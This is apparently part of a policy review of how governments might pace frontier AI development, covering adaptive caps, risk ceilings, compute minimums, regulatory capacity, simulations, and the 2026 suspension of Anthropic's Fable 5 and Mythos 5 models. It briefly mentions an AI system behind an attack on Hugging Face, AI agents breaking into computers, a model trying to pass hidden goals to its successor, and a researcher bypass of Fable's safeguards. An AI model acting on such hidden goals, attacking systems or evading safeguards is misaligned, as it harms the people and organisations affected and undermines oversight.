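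The drawback of this guarantee is that when the regulator's estimate is 40 percent, the cap holds the firm back even if the firm privately knows that the technology is good. A regulator who cared about the average outcome, and had a good idea of what firms know, might prefer a looser rule.

### Why the government would keep to the rule

To test whether a rule is time-consistent, Koh and Sanguanmoo have the regulator reconsider it at every point, including after events the rule was meant to prevent. The regulator ignores payments already made and looks for a new rule that would do at least as well with every kind of firm it still considers possible, and better with some. If it finds one, the original rule is not time-consistent.

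They describe three ways a rule can fail this test. In one, a firm might stop early or push ahead to influence the regulator and get a better rule later. Economists know a similar problem from sellers who cannot promise to keep a price high, so customers who expect a cut wait for it.

A rule can also fail because the regulator learns about the firm. The regulator might include a strict condition to guard against an exceptionally reckless firm, then want to drop the condition once the firm's conduct shows that it is not reckless. Finally, the regulator may lose its reason to impose a planned restriction as the technology grows, for example if the firm has already reached the scale the regulator planned to forbid and cannot reverse it.

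A fixed cap can easily fail the test. In the numerical example, suppose a law fixed the cap for five years when the technology had a 40 percent chance of being good. If evidence after two years raised that chance to 90 percent, scaling up would be worth 8 to society and the government would want to repeal the law, whereas an adaptive cap would already have risen.

Some adaptive rules fail too. Suppose a government adds a subsidy of 1 for reaching the cap, to encourage growth. The firm that puts the chance of a good technology at 10 percent now expects to gain 0.2 by scaling up, so it no longer holds back. The worst-case guarantee is still 2, because a firm that always goes to the cap gives society 2 on average. But removing the subsidy would never make society worse off and would sometimes prevent a harmful technology, so a government that reconsidered the rule would drop it.

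Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem generalizes this argument. Every rule with the best worst-case guarantee must set the same speed limit and let the firm scale up to it without a net charge. These rules can differ only in their payments. The regulator would later want to change any payments that encourage the firm to keep scaling up, so the adaptive speed limit is the only one of these rules it would not want to change. The proof requires a finite number of possible scales, a mild restriction in practice.

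Both theorems also hold if a dangerous technology can become good over time, for example through safety research, as long as this happens no faster at larger scales. The speed limit then gives society time to reduce the danger as well as to learn about it.

The model has only one firm, so it does not include a race. If the firm in the example had a rival and would lose 3 by letting it get ahead, the firm would scale up even when it put the chance of a good technology at 10 percent, because it would rather lose 0.8 than 3. Society could no longer rely on the firm's own caution. The guarantee of 2 might still hold, but only if the cap also accounted for the danger that rivals add.

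A foreign rival could also change the government's choice. When the chance of a good technology is 40 percent, society expects to lose 2 by scaling up. If keeping the cap would let a foreign competitor take a lead that the government counted as a loss of 4, the government would prefer to lift the cap. The second theorem does not cover a government in this position.

### Testing a product before releasing it widely

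If a company can withdraw a product, a regulator can learn by letting a few people use it first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that expects its product to do less harm to the public than the regulator expects. They first consider making the developer pay for any harm that occurs.

Suppose the developer can earn 6 by releasing the product. The regulator expects 10 of harm, while the developer expects 4. A developer that must pay for the actual harm expects to keep 2, so it releases the product, although the regulator expects a net loss of 4. Charging for the harm the regulator expects would discourage this release, but it would not correct the amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects a test to go well, so it values early use too highly and tests on too many people. A tax could correct this if the regulator knew how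 optimistic each developer was. But more optimistic developers would owe more tax, so developers would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic.

The best policy in the model is a rule with two stages. The regulator first either allows a release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it uses the results to approve a wider release or withdraw the product. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began doing something similar in 2015, when it let firms try out products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing to test this way.

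The result is less useful for a race towards more capable AI. The theoretical model has one developer, so nobody gains by releasing first, and harm begins only when people use the product. A rule about releases would not have covered the internal AI system that was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The main version of the theoretical model also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which would not be true if someone had stolen the AI system.

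A regulator who learns over time also has to decide how fast adoption should be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical progress is faster. In a race, faster progress may instead lead companies to adopt sooner, because each has more to gain from moving early.

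### Four proposals for the United States

AI Futures Project turned these ideas into specific proposals in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. AI Futures Project suggests that the government could start domestically with the simplest measure and move to more demanding ones as it becomes able to enforce them.

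| Proposal | Example setting | What changes the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | Nothing, until another measure replaces it |
| Compute minimums | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | The government adjusts the shares to measured capability |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | The permitted models improve as time passes |
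| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Outside assessors' estimates of each company's risk |

The compute minimums would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research would. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules were working. These minimums are a contingent rule only if the government announces in advance how the shares will change with capability. If officials decide the shares at each step, the policy is discretionary.

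The nine-month rule adjusts to the speed of progress without anyone changing it. If capability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, researchers have to work with models 7.5 points behind the latest ones. If progress accelerates to 40 points a year, the gap grows to 30 points. The rule therefore slows a fast race more than a slow one. AI Futures Project thinks this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt AI will soon speed up its own development, since they would expect it to have little effect. The group recommends choosing either this rule or the compute minimums, not both, although it would allow a safety minimum alongside the nine-month rule.

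AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing would be worthwhile now, but all favor trying out moderate restrictions immediately so that officials and auditors have practice when they need it. Waiting for the milestone is risky because, by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, AI might have passed more dangerous milestones or the government might have changed its mind. The conditional pauses of 2023 had the same risk.

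### What 1 percent a month means

AI Futures Project regards the risk ceiling as the best of its proposals if the government can carry it out well. Several outside organizations would have the same access to each company as its employees have. They would estimate the company's risk for a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the ceiling. The estimates have to cover future risk because nobody could correct the rule after an existential catastrophe.

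The 1 percent example comes from the worked scenario on which Gan's models are based. AI Futures Project estimates that risk ceilings could cut the probability of catastrophe in that scenario from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says that with three frontier companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

A ceiling of 1 percent a month for each company is about right for an 18-month takeoff. A 40 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which is 0.17 for each of three companies, or 0.95 percent a month over 18 months. But the ceiling is meant to slow the takeoff. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the takeoff lasted a year longer, the same total risk would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month.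 If all three companies incurred 1 percent a month for those 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 59 percent.

A monthly ceiling therefore does not limit the total risk unless something also limits the number of months. The difference could be larger in practice, because the AI Futures Project would set the ceiling above 1 percent to allow more risk late in the takeoff than at the start. Gan suggests that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly.

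Even 1 percent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. AI Futures Project compares it with the US limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

How strict the ceiling is depends heavily on who estimates the risk. An assessor who agreed with the 75 percent figure would put the average risk of a full-speed takeoff at about 2.6 percent per company per month, so the ceiling would require a large change. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger range from 5 to 10 percent. An assessor who put the risk at 10 percent would get an average of only 0.2 percent per company per month, and companies could then race for most of the takeoff without reaching the ceiling.

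### Why prefer a ceiling to fixed shares of compute?

AI Futures Project's main objection to holding capability research to a fixed share of compute is that it slows development at the wrong time. Extra months are most valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable models could help with safety research and governance, but a fixed share adds most of them earlier.

Gan's formulas support this. In one example, a rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50 percent, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. About 11 of the extra months come in the first half of the capability scale. The second half, which accounts for three quarters of the danger at full speed, takes just under 4 months instead of 3. A ceiling has the opposite pattern, because it slows the lab only once the monthly danger becomes too high.

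The other advantage of a ceiling is that companies can meet it in ways other than slowing down. Suppose a company catches a model trying to give its successor its own hidden goals. Fixed shares would let the company keep using the model, but under a ceiling, assessors would raise their estimate of the risk, giving the company a reason to withdraw the model until it had a solution. Companies would also have a reason to pay for better monitoring, or to adopt a safer method that needed ten times as much compute.

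AI Futures Project concedes that the system depends on competent assessors, and that it is hard to build an institution that can withstand pressure from companies to judge them safe. Without such an institution, the system could displace rules that are cruder but harder to game. A hostile government could also use assessments to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. Limits on compute, by contrast, apply equally to every company, and violations are easier to prove.

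A monthly ceiling also leaves out some effects of a company's work. It gives companies little reason to do safety research that would pay off only years later. And if companies cannot protect their models from theft, spending more time at low capability levels might make the country safer, because competitors would have less to steal. An assessor who looks only at the coming month could miss this benefit.

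### Limiting both danger and delay

A government worried about foreign rivals may want to promise both that danger will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Gan shows that it can make both promises only if it knows enough about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent per company per month. Without any safety research, the most capable model of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, even if nobody developed it further. Safety research must therefore halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a lab that put all its compute into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too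 short, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

The lab also needs compute for capability research, so productivity just above 57 percent may not be enough. In Gan's solution, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first year. Its compute quadruples in that time, so the capability research that would have taken half its compute at the start then takes only an eighth. The lab follows its original path exactly a year late and puts the other seven eighths into safety. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Whether any plan works between 57 and 69 percent is an open question.

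At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Customers also get no service until the takeoff ends after 30 months, and so lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Few companies could go that long without revenue. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumed, 7.5 months of safety research alone at the start would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, though still about half of the value over the first two years. Better evidence on the effects of safety research would therefore greatly reduce what customers lose under a strict ceiling.

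Without that evidence, the government has to choose whether to leave the danger or the delay uncertain. Fixed shares of compute determine when each stage of development arrives, but the danger depends on how well safety research works. A ceiling makes the monthly danger certain, but the length of the delay then depends on safety research. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive.

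A long delay at the ceiling can be worse than no rule. Spending 28 months at Gan's ceiling carries as much total hazard as racing through the whole takeoff. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points in the main scenario but has almost no effect if the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months.

Gan's results weaken AI Futures Project's case for ceilings. Gan compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Compute minimums lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The effect of the ceiling ranged from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24, and that of limiting AI research to older models from a fall of 36 to a rise of 12. Slowing down late works well if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if the danger continues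 after the takeoff. A government that doubted both would have reason to prefer compute minimums, although they raise the risk by about 5 points in a case outside the ten, where safety research achieves nothing.

Gan assumes that someone can measure the hazard and that the lab obeys. The paper also treats the rival as a fixed deadline, whereas each lab in Gan's racing model gains by speeding up when it can. This simplification matters most if safety research disappoints. The government would then find, partway through the takeoff, that it had to either abandon the ceiling or miss the deadline. If companies expected the government to abandon the ceiling, they would have less reason to invest in meeting it.

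## Whether governments have the capacity and the incentive to intervene

A government that has doubts about every rule it could adopt today might adopt none. It would let developers continue, watch what they did, and step in if their work became too dangerous. That would avoid the harm a mistaken rule could do and let the government act later on better evidence. This can work only if officials notice risky conduct in time to respond, have some means of stopping it, and want to stop it.

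The case that governments would see what developers are doing in time to intervene is already weak, because a reporting delay as long as the one after the Medicare breach could last through most of the dangerous part of a fast takeoff. Intervention also requires the means and the will, which most race models assume governments have.

### Preparing instead of regulating

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the best case for holding back. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending freely on the ability to regulate well later. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They also think nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They argue that a technology with large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and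 that the capacity to provide it takes years to build.

One argument against early rules is that governments predict technology badly and find laws hard to change. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. This second example supports the argument less than it seems to, because a cheap, capable model that SB 1047 didn't cover would have been just as unregulated without the bill.

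Winter and Bullock also reject leaving AI to the market. They argue that AI could become as important militarily as nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private individuals buy freely. They add that if a government suddenly saw the danger and was unprepared, it might regulate far too harshly, or harm the industry without protecting the public.

Winter and Bullock's program is mostly about information and staff. Companies would report to the government on their most capable models, auditors would check those reports, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers. Governments would test models themselves and help companies guard against theft, since a state cannot control the use of a model that a foreign power has already copied. Governments would also hire more specialists than they currently need, and might keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies.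 The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock think even a 5 percent chance of making the transition go better would justify almost any amount of spending.

This would greatly help a government recognize danger, but it would help much less with stopping a developer. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. The concern is reasonable, but without wider powers, well-informed officials who concluded that they had to halt a training run might need a new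 law first. By Winter and Bullock's count, only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023.

They do suggest contingent rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs, and these would partly fill the gap. But a legislature has to pass such rules before the danger is clear, which is what waiting was supposed to avoid.

Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to start building capacity, they will probably have missed the best time to act. Their argument for delaying restrictions therefore doesn't justify delaying preparation.

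### How the means to intervene could disappear

Preparation is of little use if officials are ready only after intervention can no longer work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how one plan for restraining AI could become unworkable. Under the plan, states would agree to ban training runs that exceed a set amount of computation. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and check that other states were doing the same.

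Barnett finds 15 ways to lose this option. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The table gives examples.

| What a government could lose | How it could happen | Reversibility, according to Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | Sales and smuggling spread chips too widely to track | Difficult |
| A workable limit on training | Better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs | Almost impossible |
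| Confinement of a dangerous model | Someone publishes or steals the model | Almost impossible |
| Public support for restraint | The economy and daily life come to depend on AI | Difficult |
| Agreement between states | Major powers refuse inspections | Reversible |

Better algorithms could undermine a ban on large training runs, because the ban works only while dangerous models need runs that large. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would need 10,000 chips today. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a training run of the same length would need about 41 chips after five years. If it falls sixtyfold, the run would need about three chips after two years. A government could therefore have years or only months before its limit became useless, and the current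 estimates vary too widely to tell which.

A trained model is also much harder to control than its training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and a developer that deleted them all might be unable to prove it to a rival state. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, or one that is harmless in itself but could automate the research needed to build a dangerous one.

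The argument for waiting faces a serious difficulty because the clearest evidence that a model is dangerous comes from testing it or watching people use it, and by then the easiest way to control it is gone. Barnett also finds no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a developer trains a model what it will be able to do.

He recommends several measures to keep the option open:

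- Governments would find existing stocks of AI chips and require new ones to verify their location in order to work.
- They would encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip manufacturing in a few places.
- They would fund ways to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one.
- Companies would have to report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and the United States and China would begin to exchange information, for example on the locations of large data centers.

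Winter and Bullock also want reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But compulsory location tracking and limits on chip sales would burden manufacturers and buyers in ways that Winter and Bullock's program mostly avoids. Barnett considers the drawbacks of his measures small compared with losing the option.

Barnett does not estimate how likely any of these losses is or when it might occur. His plan also requires every major power to be confident that no other is cheating. A government that wanted only to slow its own companies for a year could tolerate a lot of hidden chips abroad, and AI Futures Project expects auditors and ordinary enforcement to be enough within one country. Governments could therefore still be able to impose a short domestic slowdown after they have lost the ability to join a verified global halt. But Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI needs largely the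 same monitoring as stopping it, and that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals.

### An industry that grows while officials learn

A government could have the technical means to intervene in AI but lose the political ability to do so. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a race between policymakers and the industry they regulate. A government can impose the right rules on a familiar technology before the industry becomes powerful, but officials do not yet know the right rules for AI, and they learn mainly by seeing people use it. The industry has to grow for them to learn, and as it grows it gains the power to block whatever they decide.

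In the two-developer game described earlier, suppose the industry's growth doubles the highest possible political cost of intervening from 10 to 20. The probability that the government acts then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the penalty needed to keep both developers careful rises from 7.5 to 15. If officials meanwhile learn that the danger is worse than they thought, so that intervening is worth 8 to the government instead of 4, the probability returns to 0.4. Waiting therefore weakens the threat of intervention unless the value that officials see in acting grows at least as fast as the political cost.

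According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers account for, where those voters live, how much the public sympathizes with it, and how much money it can spend, so power does not grow in strict proportion to market value. Money can start to matter quickly, as it did when the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Early entrants can also lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies then have reason to copy that technology, and other, possibly safer, approaches go unexplored.

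Callander proposes creating an independent agency for AI before the industry is strong enough to shape it. He suggests that finance might look different today if the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of after it. He accepts that the industry could capture such an agency. His other remedy is to keep the sources of political power in separate companies, for example by separating the businesses with the most money from those with many employees and popular products. The separate companies would lobby against each other, and officials might learn something from what each said about the others' technology.

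Callander gives no measurements to support his argument. He considers how growth strengthens the industry, but growth could also create opponents, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. AI companies also don't always want the same thing, as OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules suggests. His strongest point is that a legislature is more likely to succeed in creating an agency early, because a new agency does the industry little harm while it has few powers. Winter and Bullock also see a need to act early, but they don't give this reason and mainly discuss how long it takes to build expertise.

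### Moving abroad, or threatening to

Companies can also weaken a government's resolve by moving their work elsewhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe this as a game with three steps. First, a government regulates activity in its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in that country. If they evade it, the government either tolerates this or extends its law to conduct in other countries.

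Google's book-scanning project is an example of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and European users could still search the results. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of a government extending its legal reach. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress required US companies to hand over such data wherever they kept it. Evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond in this way.

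Governments have less incentive to intervene when they compete for companies. A company that moves can bring its new host jobs, exports and taxes, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules weak while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues describe Ireland's relationship with technology companies this way.

AI models are easy to supply from abroad, which makes evading regulation more attractive. But Lancieri and colleagues also note that large physical assets make evasion costly, because a government can seize them. Frontier developers depend on very large data centers, which they could hardly move, though they could build new ones in another country. A slowdown policy that took effect quickly would therefore be harder to escape than one companies expected to last for many years.

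If officials worry enough that a company will leave, the company may influence regulation without moving. Lancieri and colleagues report that technology companies used the international AI race to press California's governor into vetoing the 2024 bill, and that Apple and Meta withheld models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. They expect countries to adopt different rules and cooperate only occasionally, because governments consider leadership in AI too important to accept another country's rules. They would expect more cooperation if countries came to agree that AI threatened humanity. Their game is described in words, without numerical payoffs, so we cannot use it to estimate how strict a rule must be before companies leave.

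### Governments that speed up the race

A government that sees developers racing might even help them go faster. If it fears a foreign rival more than an accident, news of rapid progress abroad gives it a reason to remove rules, subsidize companies or speed up permits. In the two-developer game, this would be a negative penalty, or a reward for racing. The rival government would then see faster progress abroad and have the same reason to respond.

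Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy of giving up oversight to win an AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He quotes several of its defenders. US Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, argued that President Biden's executive order had hampered American companies with no prospect that China would hamper its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to Congress in 2023 that a US pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

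These defenders make a serious argument that if a hostile state would build dangerous AI anyway, a domestic slowdown might change who controls it without making it safer. Winter and Bullock, who want more government capacity, also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

Abiri replies that the policy makes sense only if faster development produces a lasting lead, oversight slows companies enough to matter, and arriving first increases security on balance.

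Abiri cites the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models, the gap fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers.

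The data end in early 2025. Scores on an established test also tend to converge as the best models approach full marks, so the scores may understate differences in harder work. Abiri's opponents could also accept that a lead lasts only months, because even a short lead could be decisive in a takeoff as fast as the one in Gan's scenario, if the leader could use it to pull further ahead. But a country that is a year ahead can slow down for several months and still arrive first, so a durable lead is as much a reason to slow down as to race.

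Abiri gives examples of regulation that sped companies up or at least did not slow them down. Britain's scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and funded it through fees. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive and reports that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

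In 2023 China's government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept compulsory security assessments, and Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot. Sacks was therefore wrong to suggest that China would not restrain its companies, but the delay also supports the view that oversight can slow a developer down.

Abiri's examples help even less with a slowdown policy, which is meant to delay development. To defend a six-month pause, a government has to argue that the delay reduces danger by more than the loss of any lead increases it, and showing that good regulation saves time doesn't establish that.

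That makes the assumption about security the most important of the three. Abiri argues that racing without safeguards makes countries less secure, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, later through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through systems that nobody controls. Because capabilities spread quickly, a country that rushes to build them may soon face adversaries that have them too. His case is stronger here, but it depends on how much the rival relies on copying the leader. Restraint at home removes less of the danger if the rival would have built the same system at about the same time anyway. But if the rival is mostly copying, as Abiri's own evidence of rapid catching up suggests, slowing the leader also slows the rival. A government deciding whether to fear falling behind should find out which of these is closer to the truth.

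### Simulated governments

No country has yet gone through the kind of takeoff Gan describes, so some researchers have used simulations to study how governments might behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams of players represent states and AI companies. Each turn, the teams choose which policies and AI research to pursue, and the facilitator works out what happens.

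Governments fell behind the companies in most sessions and usually reacted to problems after they appeared. Their policies were often too modest to stay relevant for long. Players sometimes took strong action on safety early, then turned to other goals. AI became the deciding issue in a US presidential election in only a few sessions, and only near the end. In most sessions, states also took part in the race by supporting companies with money, contracts or partnerships.

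These results fit the worries about attention and acceleration, but they are weak evidence for them. The designers built the companies' lead into the game. The three facilitators also helped design it, judged the results of players' actions, and are among the paper's authors. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. At least 39 sessions included people working in or training for AI development or governance, who may think about AI quite differently from a cabinet with other crises to deal with. The fact that governments fell behind in most sessions is therefore not an estimate of how often real governments would. The game is more useful for finding weak points in a plan. For example, it gives a government reason to check whether its AI agency would keep its funding after ministers lost interest.

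A systems-dynamics model from June 2026 represents the politics with equations instead of players, tracking quantities that build up over time and affect one another. Growing AI capability speeds up its own growth, but it also harms people and makes AI harder to control. Both effects create public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows capability growth. Activists speed up the step from grievance to regulation, and companies with an interest in continued growth obstruct it.

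The modellers also built a smaller version with only a growing capability and a limit on it. Two equations reproduce the behavior they describe. Capability, C, grows at the rate a(C − L) per year, and the strength of the limit, L, grows at the rate b(C − L), so the gap between them changes at the rate (a − b)(C − L). If b is smaller than a, the gap widens and capability grows exponentially. If a and b are equal, capability grows by the same amount every year. Capability eventually levels off only if b is larger than a.

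The level at which capability stops rising matters as much as whether it stops. Suppose the gap is 1 at the start and a is 0.5. Capability then rises by 1 more unit before it stops if b is 1, but by 5 units if b is 0.6. A political system that responds only slightly faster than capability grows will eventually restrain AI, but capability may be far above the safety threshold by then.

The full model does not estimate b for any real country. Its builders scaled every quantity from 0 to 1 and revised the causal links when the results looked implausible, so its curves partly reflect what they already believed. They have not yet tested how much the results change under different assumptions. The model also uses a smooth average rate of incidents instead of individual ones, although one shocking event may change politics more than many small ones. Its builders regard the simulated curves mainly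 as a check on whether their causal account is consistent.

That account is more useful than the curves. Between an incident and a restriction, the public has to learn what happened and care about it, and politicians have to respond. This takes time, and some of the pressure disappears along the way. The modellers therefore think that even a light transparency law could matter if it helped governments react sooner. They also point out that pressure can grow, because the public may react more strongly than an incident warrants and politicians may act before voters ask them to. In the small model, either response would raise b. Lobbying would lower it, as would voluntary pledges that made a law seem unnecessary.

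## How governments reacted to frontier developers in 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted within a day of a warning about a new AI model, and the model's developer withdrew it from every customer. Later that summer, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. Neither the inquiries that followed nor the accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September limited how fast the companies could develop AI. To compare these reactions, we need to know what officials knew, how soon they acted, what they required developers to do, and whether they were responding to racing or to something else.

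### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June it released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

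No law required Anthropic to get permission for the launch. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Quartz reported that the administration had scrapped an earlier version partly because it feared slowing development and losing ground to China. Anthropic did test Fable's safeguards with the US government before the launch, and says it received explicit approval to release the model.

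On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers described a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

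Anthropic did not take the two models down, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required a license before anyone outside the United States, or any foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. He did not order a complete shutdown, but the requirement took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

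### Reasons and objections

Officials gave more than one reason for the export limits on Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn, 2026). Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Mythos, according to Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Gizmodo relayed a newspaper report that Anthropic had given access to a South Korean company that officials believed had ties to China, and had later revoked it. According to that report, officials were preparing to act before Fable's launch, and Amazon's call only determined the timing.

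Officials also complained about how Anthropic had behaved. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official said the company knew someone might get around the safeguards and released the model anyway. Another told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It said the government had described its evidence only verbally, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted a law to set out a clear and fair process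 for doing so.

Later testing supports part of this objection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model tested could do the same. Anthropic was testing its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The bypass alone therefore looks like a weak reason for the suspension. The tests do not address the suspected Chinese access, for which the public evidence consists of claims by unnamed sources.

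### The return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and users worldwide regained access to Fable the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had set off the suspension. Anthropic says the researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

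Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious misuse, and computing power for official testing. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas and colleagues.

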